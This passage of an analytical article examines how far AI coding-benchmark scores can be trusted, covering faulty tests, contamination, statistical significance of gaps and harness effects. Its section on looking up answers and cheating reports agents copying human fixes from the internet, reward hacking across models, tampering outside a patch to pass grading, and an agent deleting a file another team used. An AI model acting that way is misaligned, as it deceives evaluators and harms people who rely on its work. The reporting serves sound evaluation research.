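| Underspecified prompt | The task omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Lower, because the agent has to guess |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lower, because following the instructions leads to failure |
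| Low-coverage tests | The tests skip part of what the task asked for | Higher, because incomplete code passes |

The first three faults lower scores overall, but they also favour any model with prior exposure to the tests' requirements. A misleading prompt can even penalise the model that follows instructions most closely.

Scale AI then repaired its own benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this doesn't mean two-thirds of the grades were wrong. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading program or the software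 environment, and many of the repairs only narrowed which tests the grader ran.

One repaired task was to build a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the agent was to use the name of its folder. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". None of the four agents that Dan and colleagues ran on the old version passed. After the repair added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five agents in a later comparison passed.

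### 587 passes and 482 sound tasks

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. If the agent review's count of 200 is right, at least 56 were. The real numbers are probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task.

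Lax tests explain some of these passes. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the fault that engineers named most often was low test coverage, which can let incomplete code pass. But at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with a different main fault.

The model may have guessed the missing requirement correctly, since the surrounding code often suggests a convention and many programmers would make the same choice. Aggarwal and Hu give four examples of tasks that nearly all the leading agents pass, even though the tests accept only one arbitrary choice, such as a particular order for a list. The model may also have remembered the fix from its training data or found it online during the test. The agent review's lower count also suggests that some of the 249 tasks may not be broken.

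The totals can't show which explanation is right, or whether the leader deserved its lead. The other leading model passed about 428 tasks (58.6%), and the 159 tasks separating the two could all be sound or all be broken. Finding out would require the results for each task.

Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, checked how accurately the tests in DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro grade individual patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve itself gives SWE-bench Pro's rates as 8% and 25%.

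With the first pair of figures, a model that writes correct code for a share *p* of tasks should score

0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*) = 0.085 + 0.675*p*.

If the error rates are the same for every model, the ranking doesn't change, but a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.75. This may be one reason models looked closer together on SWE-bench Pro than on newer tests.

The formula also implies that a perfect programmer would score only 76%, below the 80.3% one model got. The 30 sampled tasks may have been worse than average, or the model may have met the tests' unstated requirements more often than correct code usually does, through good guesses, memory or look-ups.

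Datacurve had an interest in showing that SWE-bench Pro, a competing benchmark, was faulty, and it used a language model as the judge. But OpenAI and Scale AI also found widespread faults in SWE-bench Pro, even though Scale AI had an interest in showing that it was sound. The near-zero rates for DeepSWE come from Datacurve's own check of 30 tasks.

### What happens to the ranking when researchers fix the tests

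Some faults lower all scores alike. Dan and colleagues compared results before and after repairs to the instructions for 27 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Every agent they tested had failed the same 18 tasks before the repairs, so those 18 couldn't have affected the ranking. All the leading agents now solve 15 of them. At least one agent had solved each of the other nine tasks before the repairs, and faults in such tasks can favour one model over another.

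The same is true of the 51 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all of the top ten leaderboard entries fail. Liu and colleagues doubt that faulty tests are the main cause. The developers who screened the benchmark in 2024 expected a third of the 51 to take more than an hour, and they rated the tasks that all ten entries solve as much easier. Aggarwal and Hu, however, flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top thirty entries solve. Both findings can be true, since a longer change has more details that a test can require. But difficulty can't fully explain the failures, because Aggarwal and Hu found that among tasks of similar difficulty, agents' success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on the flagged ones.

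Aggarwal and Hu also measured the effect on the ranking. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, removing only requirements that the task had never stated. The old code still had to fail the new tests, and the human fix had to pass them. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top thirty entries, and 61% passed. If all of these should have passed, each entry would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places.

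The largest and smallest gains differ by 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, while the top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. On this evidence, overly strict tests hurt some agents more than others, which can change the ranking in a way that equal gains would not.

There are two reasons to discount the result. First, some of the regraded patches are probably wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the passing patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. They therefore treat the gains as an upper limit. Second, neighbouring entries on this leaderboard typically differ by a single task, so almost any change to the tests would change their order.

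Stricter tests also change the rankings. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, an earlier project that added tests to catch wrong patches. About a fifth of the previously passing patches from the top thirty entries failed the new tests, and all thirty entries changed rank.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks a benchmark's instructions, software environment and grading for faults, and ran it on 168 benchmarks. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how some models ranked.

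Reviewers confirmed 23 of a sample of 25 serious faults that the agent had reported in SWE-bench Verified, so most of its flags appear to be right. The rise in scores is harder to interpret because, in one mode, the agent reads records of earlier attempts and may search more thoroughly for faults in tasks that models failed. Removing those tasks would raise scores even if the tasks had no faults. Wang and colleagues tested for this problem.

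These studies show that faults in the tests can change the ranking of agents with similar scores. They give less reason to doubt large gaps, because overly strict tests seem to have lowered the score of any leading SWE-bench Verified entry by at most 12 points.

Some large gaps between models also remain after the tasks are repaired. On the 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% in October 2026, with Claude Opus 5 first. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%. Dan and colleagues also report that Astra solved 46 of 51 especially hard tasks and Gemini solved 30, while the two models tied on the other 591. At least two of five model families had failed each of the 51 tasks, and experts had reviewed them, so faulty tests are unlikely to explain the gap. However, choosing tasks by past failures can disadvantage the models that failed them.

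### Did the models already know the answers?

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench tasks are especially exposed because they come from popular open-source projects whose later versions contain the fixes. Researchers look for contamination mainly by asking models to recall the fixes, comparing older tasks with newer ones, and writing new tasks.

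In its February audit, OpenAI tried the first approach on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For every SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5 questioned each model for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details the model could only know from having seen the task. A judge rated the answers, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced some fixes or descriptions. For the Django username bug, used earlier to explain grading, Gemini wrote out the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change when given only the task's identifier.

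This shows that models from three companies had seen some of the tasks, but not which model had the greatest advantage. OpenAI published examples and didn't report how many of the tasks each model had seen. Also, a model that can recite a fix when pressed may not use it when working normally.

OpenAI has some evidence that memorization affects scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which is 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. For one of these tasks, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model may have solved the other 30 tasks for different reasons.

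Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models read only a bug report and had to name the file containing the bug. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Having memorized the tasks would produce this gap, but so would general familiarity with well-known projects. A model that has read a lot about Django may know where usernames are handled without having seen the benchmark task.

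The evidence from task dates suggests that memory did not drive the scores. Models that relied on memory might do better on older fixes, which have had more time to spread through training data. Liu and colleagues compared the year of each fix with the share of the top ten entries that solved it. The correlation was −0.069 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to +0.012), so they detected no effect of age.

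This is weak evidence against contamination, and Liu and colleagues call age only a proxy for it. All of the fixes are older than the benchmark, which came out in 2023, so a recent model's training data could include all of them. A stronger test would compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends.

New tasks give the clearest comparison, so Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's from scratch. Mercor's new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified are more informative here because they can be compared with the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 17 points relative to Claude Fable 5 when tested on the new tasks instead of the originals. The new tasks are few and may differ in other ways, but so large a change suggests that familiarity with the originals had helped Fable 5 much more than DeepSeek.

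SWE-bench Pro appears to be less contaminated. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But the public tasks are older than the models now being tested, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their repairs do not address memorised solutions. The scores of 99% on the repaired version may therefore be partly due to memorisation.

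### Looking up answers and cheating

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to look it up. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Public benchmarks are vulnerable because the real fix is usually online. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that agents had retrieved existing fixes on that benchmark. CAIS blocked the routes it knew of and warned that stronger models might find others.

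Looking up solutions online can change a model's score a great deal. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied the human solution from the internet on 351 SWE-bench Pro tasks. With access blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes are worth 15.6 percentage points on the benchmark's 731 tasks. They also cite another group's repair of the benchmark, in which blocking look-ups turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 23 points if the model attempted all 731 tasks.

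Models differ in how often they look up answers. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 open internet access, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but a model that looks up half the answers could easily outscore one that programs better but looks up few. For public tasks, a score from a run with open internet access is therefore poor evidence of ability.

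A related problem is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by satisfying the check without doing the work. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents do this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios are set in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

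| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are much larger than most gaps in coding scores. But they don't mean that 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's passes on a coding benchmark are false, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers harmful shortcuts unrelated to a grader. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. Benchmark tasks may also offer far fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios written to study cheating.

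Dan and colleagues directly checked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that came within 0.3 points of Astra on DeepSWE. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, they graded each patch twice, once where the agent had worked and once in a clean copy of the project. They report three tasks where Gemini passed the first grading by tampering with something outside its patch, then failed the second. Three tasks out of 642 are less than half a point, so Gemini gained little from tampering on this benchmark, even though it cheats often in Gray Swan's scenarios. Claude Opus 5 also tampered in this way at least once.

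All of these counts could be too low, because detection is imperfect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent has used one. NIST cautions that its figures include only the cases its tools detected.

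Undetected cheating is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lead the hardest coding tests. Their models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's ranking. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat far more, yet Grok trails well behind on FrontierCode 2.0 and Gemini on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If some cheating goes undetected on those tests, the real gap may be wider than the gap in scores.

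## When is a gap between two scores larger than chance?

Two equally able agents would rarely get the same score, even with perfect tests and no cheating. The benchmark might happen to contain more tasks that suit one of them, or one might have luckier attempts. A gap is evidence that one agent is better only if it is larger than luck alone would usually produce.

### Two sources of chance

If SWE-bench Verified had contained 500 different tasks, some agents would have scored higher and others lower. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation data noise. Rerunning the benchmark doesn't reveal it, because the tasks stay the same.

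Wang calls the other source, the luck of a single attempt, prediction noise. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a small early difference can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same Django task, both at temperature zero, a setting that in theory removes the randomness. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

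Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a model's score varies between identical runs. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in one harness. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference on these tasks, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. Two runs are enough for a 5-point difference, and one is enough for 10 points.

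The best of these models solved only about 64% of the tasks. The score of an agent that solves nearly every task on every attempt has less room to vary, so the leading models of late 2026 may need fewer runs on this benchmark, though perhaps not on harder ones.

### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between an agent's measured pass rate and the rate it would get over all the tasks that could have been set. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, each attempted once, it is

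SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so its interval runs from about 72% to 88%. If it solves 400 of 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

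| Tasks | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 80% | 95% margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 6.2 points | 4.9 points | ±9.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 113 (DeepSWE) | 4.7 points | 3.8 points | ±7.4 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |

These figures account for chance in both the model's runs and the selection of tasks, but only for a single attempt at each task. Averaging several attempts per task reduces only the variation between runs. In an example of Miller's, the probability of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, and variation between runs makes up two-thirds of the variance with one attempt per task. Making five attempts per task then reduces the standard error by about a third. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than 42%, so any further reduction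 requires more tasks.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and an agent that does well on one Django task will probably do well on others, so the 500 tasks may provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives.

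Both scores in a comparison are uncertain, so two agents near 80% would have to differ by about 5 points on 500 tasks, or 11 points on 100 tasks, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many published gaps are much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the top three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. For a single run of 66 tasks, a score at this level has a standard error of 5.8 points, nearly twice the gap between first and third.

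### Comparing two agents task by task

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. Usually both agents attempt the same tasks and find mostly the same ones hard. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the difference hardly changes. A paired test makes use of this overlap by comparing the agents task by task. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from a general leaderboard, the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

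Suppose agent A solves 396 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 382, which are the scores of the first and eighth entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Suppose also that they disagree on 60 tasks:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 359 | 37 |
| A fails | 23 | 81 |

The 359 tasks that both solve and the 81 that both fail reveal nothing about which agent is better. The *exact McNemar test* uses only the other 60. If the agents were equally able, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, with A the winner half the time. The p-value is the probability that 60 tosses split at least as unevenly as 37 to 23, in either direction:

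*p* = 2 × [C(60,37) + C(60,38) + … + C(60,60)] / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.09.

Here C(60,37) is the number of ways A could win exactly 37 of the 60. Equally able agents would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 60 disagreements, that requires a split of at least 39 to 21, or a gap of 18 tasks. Treating the same two scores as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.29, so pairing lowers the p-value considerably, but not below 0.05.

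The same 14-task gap can also be strong evidence. If the agents had disagreed on only 20 tasks and A had won 17 of them, the p-value would be about 0.003. A reader can't tell from the scores alone how many tasks the agents disagreed on.

With one attempt per task, a gap between two agents must be at least six tasks to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that if the agents' results differ on five tasks, the p-value is 0.063 even when all five favour the same agent. With six tasks, it is 0.031. A six-task gap is 1.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, 6 points on 100 tasks and 9 points on 66. The gap usually has to be larger, because each agent solves some tasks that the other fails. On a 48-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a real gap of 20.7 points is needed for an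 80% chance of detecting it. The most accurate agent on that subset cost $171 to run and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated attempts. Wang compared two versions of a model, trained differently from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference, while a paired one found a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging results from five successive stages of training raised this to 3.5, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

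Researchers who report uncertainty sometimes use tests that ignore the pairing of results by task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model before and after extra training. The model solved 439 of 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks before the training and 474 after, and a test for independent samples gave a p-value of 0.059. A paired test would have given a p-value below 0.05 if the two versions' results differed on fewer than about 300 tasks, and they probably differed on far fewer.

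Comparing many models makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. Eleven agents make 55 pairs, and even if all eleven were equally able, two or three pairs would be expected to have p-values below 0.05. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in its results on 110 game-programming tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 34.5%. Of the 29 tasks that only one of them solved, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 and GPT-5.5 solved 8. The p-value is 0.024 for this pair alone but 0.482 after the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of comparisons. After the correction, 27 of the 55 pairs still differed significantly.

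A buyer who decided to compare these two models before seeing the scores can use the uncorrected value, 0.024. Someone who searched the table for interesting gaps should use the corrected value.

### The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard under a paired test

SWE-bench's maintainers publish which tasks each leaderboard entry solved, so anyone can run paired tests on the entries. Liu and colleagues did this for all 134 SWE-bench Verified entries with such records in July 2026.

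They first counted the tasks that some agents in a given group solve and others fail, since only those tasks can separate the agents. Of the 500 tasks, 468 do so among all 134 entries, 319 among the top fifty, 164 among the top ten and 36 between the top two. A comparison between leading agents therefore depends on far fewer tasks than a comparison between a leader and a weak agent.

Liu and colleagues also measured *nesting*, the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger agent also solves. For the two leaders, it was 378 out of 396, or 0.955. Among pairs of the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the median was 0.935. If each agent's successes were scattered at random over the tasks, the median would have been 0.774. They take this as a sign that the leading agents have converged.

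However, the random baseline treats all tasks as equally hard. When some tasks are easy for everyone, even agents with little else in common will have nested successes. Weak agents are also nested well above their baseline, at 0.712 against 0.370. In GameEngineBench, which tested newer models, Fable 5 solved 30 of the 38 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved. That nesting of 0.79 is about the same as for older SWE-bench agents with similar scores. High nesting among the leaders may therefore largely reflect their high scores.

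The leaders add little to one another, which is stronger evidence for Liu and colleagues' view. Together, the top ten solved 449 tasks, 53 more (10.6 points) than the best of them alone. Some of that gain comes from having ten attempts at each task. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a single agent gained 12.7 points when it had five attempts at each task and only one had to succeed, although that agent was weaker and had more room to improve.

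Liu and colleagues then ran the exact McNemar test on each neighbouring pair in the top thirty. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The scores were too close together for neighbours to pass the test, whatever the agents' true abilities. The first and thirtieth entries are only 44 solved tasks apart, so neighbours' totals typically differ by one task, while their outcomes differ on about 61 tasks. With that many differing outcomes, the totals must be 17 tasks apart for the result to be significant.

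The test did better on the original SWE-bench test set, which Liu and colleagues call the Test split, where it separated 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. This split has 2,294 tasks, and its 24 entries score from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a typical gap of 42 tasks between neighbours. The test can evidently detect differences when there are many tasks and the agents' scores are far enough apart.

In place of thirty ranks, Liu and colleagues propose tiers. They go down the list and keep adding entries to a tier until one differs significantly from the tier's leader, which then starts the next tier. This gives three tiers:

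- 8 entries that solved 382 to 396 tasks
- 12 entries that solved 362 to 378 tasks
- 10 entries that solved 352 to 359 tasks

With the Holm correction there are only two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary either way. An agent that solved 382 tasks is in the top tier and one that solved 378 is not, yet agents within the top tier differ by as many as 14 tasks. Tiers give a buyer a reasonable shortlist, but they don't show that agents in the same tier are equally good.

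Liu and colleagues also tested dropping tasks that no longer separate the leaders, a popular remedy for crowded leaderboards. Rescoring the top thirty on the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty widened the spread from 8.8 points to 18.7. A paired test still separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs, because it already ignores tasks on which both agents do equally well. Terminal-Bench's practice of removing solved tasks therefore makes the benchmark cheaper to run and the gaps look bigger, but it does not provide stronger evidence that the agents differ.

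New tasks help if one agent wins clearly more of the disagreements than the other. A paired test needs roughly 1.96²/*r*² disagreements, where *r* is the difference between the two agents' wins divided by the total number of disagreements. If one agent wins 60% of them, *r* is 0.2 and about 96 disagreements are enough, which would take about 900 tasks at the rate at which leading agents disagree. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical neighbouring pair would need 26,000 tasks if the new ones were like the existing ones, on which the leaders' wins and losses nearly cancel out.

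### Have coding agents converged?

The results in Liu and colleagues' *Coding Agents Have Converged* support a narrower claim than the title, because a non-significant result can hide a real difference. In the earlier example of 396 and 382 solved tasks, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.2 to +5.8 points, so the agents could be equal or A could be nearly six points better. The case for equality is stronger for the two actual leaders, each of which solved 18 tasks that the other did not. The interval for their difference is ±2.4 points, so any real difference between them on this kind of task is probably small.

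Smaller benchmarks can rarely show that two agents perform similarly. On their 48-task subset, Srinivasan and Menzies could not tell the two agents apart in 40% of pairs, but they could show that the two were within 10 points of each other in only 4.8% of pairs.

Among the top thirty agents, the test found a significant difference in 194 of the 435 possible pairs, and in 41 after the Holm correction. An agent near the top of the list is probably better at these tasks than one near the bottom, even though no agent differs significantly from the one ranked directly below it.

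The entries are also old, with the newest dating from 2025. Their best score is 79.2%, whereas Mercor's November 2026 board has Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%. If Mercor ran the same 500 tasks once, Opus 5.5 solved about 491 and failed nine. The older leader could have solved at most those nine tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, while Opus 5.5 would have solved at least 95 that the older leader failed. Any reasonable test would find that difference larger than chance. Liu and colleagues' audit shows that a group of 2025 agents had become hard to tell apart on one benchmark. Their successors have since scored much higher.

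The same arithmetic suggests that some of the newer models differ by more than chance, even on this nearly exhausted benchmark. The fifth model on Mercor's board scored 93.5%, or about 467 tasks. It could have solved at most nine tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, and in that case Opus 5.5 would have solved 33 that it failed, which gives a p-value below 0.001. Two models with scores near 100% can disagree on only a few tasks, so a small gap between them can be stronger evidence of a difference than a larger gap between mid-range scores. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still come from memorised solutions or faulty tests, which matter most on the last few tasks.

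### Weighting the projects equally

Even a statistically significant difference on SWE-bench Verified is measured on a set of tasks dominated by Django. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) recalculated the scores of the same 134 entries so that each of the 12 projects counted equally.

Individual scores changed by up to 12.0 points. Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5, which had been tied for first, fell from 79.2% to 76.8%. TRAE, an agent running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell only from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. But their intervals, 69.0% to 83.3% for Live-SWE-agent and 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE, overlap almost completely.

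Huang then examined the 45 possible pairs in the original top ten, naming a winner only if the interval excluded zero and the lead was at least 2 points. Six pairs met both conditions. Five of them kept about the same gap under both weightings, while the sixth pair's gap depended strongly on the weighting. The evidence was too weak to name a winner in the other 39. After adjusting for making 45 comparisons at once, Huang found no clear winner in any pair.

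Part of this uncertainty comes from the reweighting. Projects with few tasks now count as much as Django, so a few results can move a score, and the intervals are about twice as wide as for the plain pass rate. Equal weighting also isn't more correct than the original mixture, since a company that builds websites with Django might reasonably want Django to count for even more. The study's main lesson for such a company is that an agent's leaderboard lead may not carry over to the company's own mix of projects.

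### Which benchmarks publish their uncertainty

Most of the newer benchmarks described earlier give a model four or five attempts at each task, but in Liu and colleagues' analysis, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has one run per entry.

Published margins are harder to interpret, because they don't all cover the same kinds of luck. Terminal-Bench gives a margin beside every score. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.1% ± 2.0. Snorkel AI's *terminal bench 2 0* describes the margins on version 2.0 as 95% confidence intervals and notes that those of the top ten overlap heavily. But according to Wang, Terminal-Bench's intervals cover only the luck of the run, meaning how much a score would change if the tester ran the same tasks again. For a single run of version 2.1's 89 tasks, a margin covering both kinds of luck would be ±7.8 points.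 Terminal-Bench's five attempts per task reduce this, but only to about ±5 in Miller's example.

The narrower margin is appropriate for someone who cares only about those 89 tasks. It is too narrow for most readers, who want to know how a model will do on other tasks.

Mercor's margin on APEX-SWE, about six points either way, is close to the ±6.6 points that the formula gives for one run of 200 tasks at 65%, so it probably includes the variation from the choice of tasks. La and colleagues calculated intervals for GameEngineBench by resampling their tasks, and Fable 5's interval was 37.3% to 55.5%. They also published the result of every paired test. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web development, repeats the whole test three times for closed models and reports the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each varied by about 0.025 on its 0-to-1 scale, much more than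 the 0.001 gap between them.

If the scores in OpenAI's September table are treated as separate single runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks, two scores near 55% would have to differ by about 17 points to be significant. The 38.8-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is well above that threshold. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals little more than one task and could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's seven-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol might be significant if the models were compared task by task over repeated attempts, but checking would require both models' results on each task, not just their overall scores.

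## How much of a score comes from the harness?

The leading models mostly run in different harnesses on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode, so even a gap in scores far too large to be chance may not come from the models. Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. In one experiment, changing the harness produced nearly eight times as much variance in scores as changing the model. In a statistical analysis of two public leaderboards, the model accounted for more than 80% of the variance in ability wherever the data could separate its effect from the harness's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared very different ranges of models.

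### How a harness changes results

A language model retains nothing between steps, so before each one the harness assembles the text the model will read, called its *context*, from the task description, the model's earlier actions and the output of its commands. The context must fit in the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, and a few long test logs can fill a small window.

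Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured how much context handling can affect a score. Lewis ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two versions of one harness. The plain version kept the whole history and stopped when it filled the context window. The other version shortened older command output once the window was half full, told the model to change course when it kept repeating a failing command, and corrected or blocked a few troublesome commands. With a 20,480-token window, the plain version solved 43 tasks and the other solved 72. With a 262,144-token window, the results were close. The changes therefore helped mainly when the model was running out of context space, which is most likely with small windows and very long tasks. Lewis tested the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

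The harness also supplies the model's tools. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, on 350 bug-fixing tasks in two set-ups, both using the model GLM 5.1. In the cruder set-up, the model had to write out its patch as text. The grading program couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches because of small errors in line numbers or formatting, and the agent solved only 19.3% of the tasks. In the other set-up, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software extracted the patch, and the agent solved 71.2%.

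Once the basic tools work, extra ones may add little. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45 hard tasks.

Harnesses differ in how they recover from problems. For example, when a model's response is cut off at a length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source harness, does not. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses tested. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. Cut-off responses therefore probably caused part of the deficit, although chance could also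 explain the increase (p = 0.076).

Harnesses differ in whether they make the agent check its work before submitting it and in what happens when the agent is stuck. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares the failures of three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, each running two models on the same 50 command-line tasks. OpenHands submitted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of its 100 attempts, even though it includes explicit verification steps. Goose and OpenCode never did, but compared with OpenHands, Goose gave up more often and OpenCode ran out of time more often. Each harness failed in much the same way with both models, so these patterns seem to come from the harness.

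Finally, the harness or the tester stops the run. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) stopped agents after 20 minutes and graded whatever they had written. Of the 81 attempts that hit the limit, 22 passed, and 11 of those came from Claude Opus 4.8 running in deepagents, a harness that works with models from any company. If Arjmandi had counted unfinished attempts as failures, that agent's pass rate would have fallen from 50% to about 43%.

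### What each kind of comparison can show

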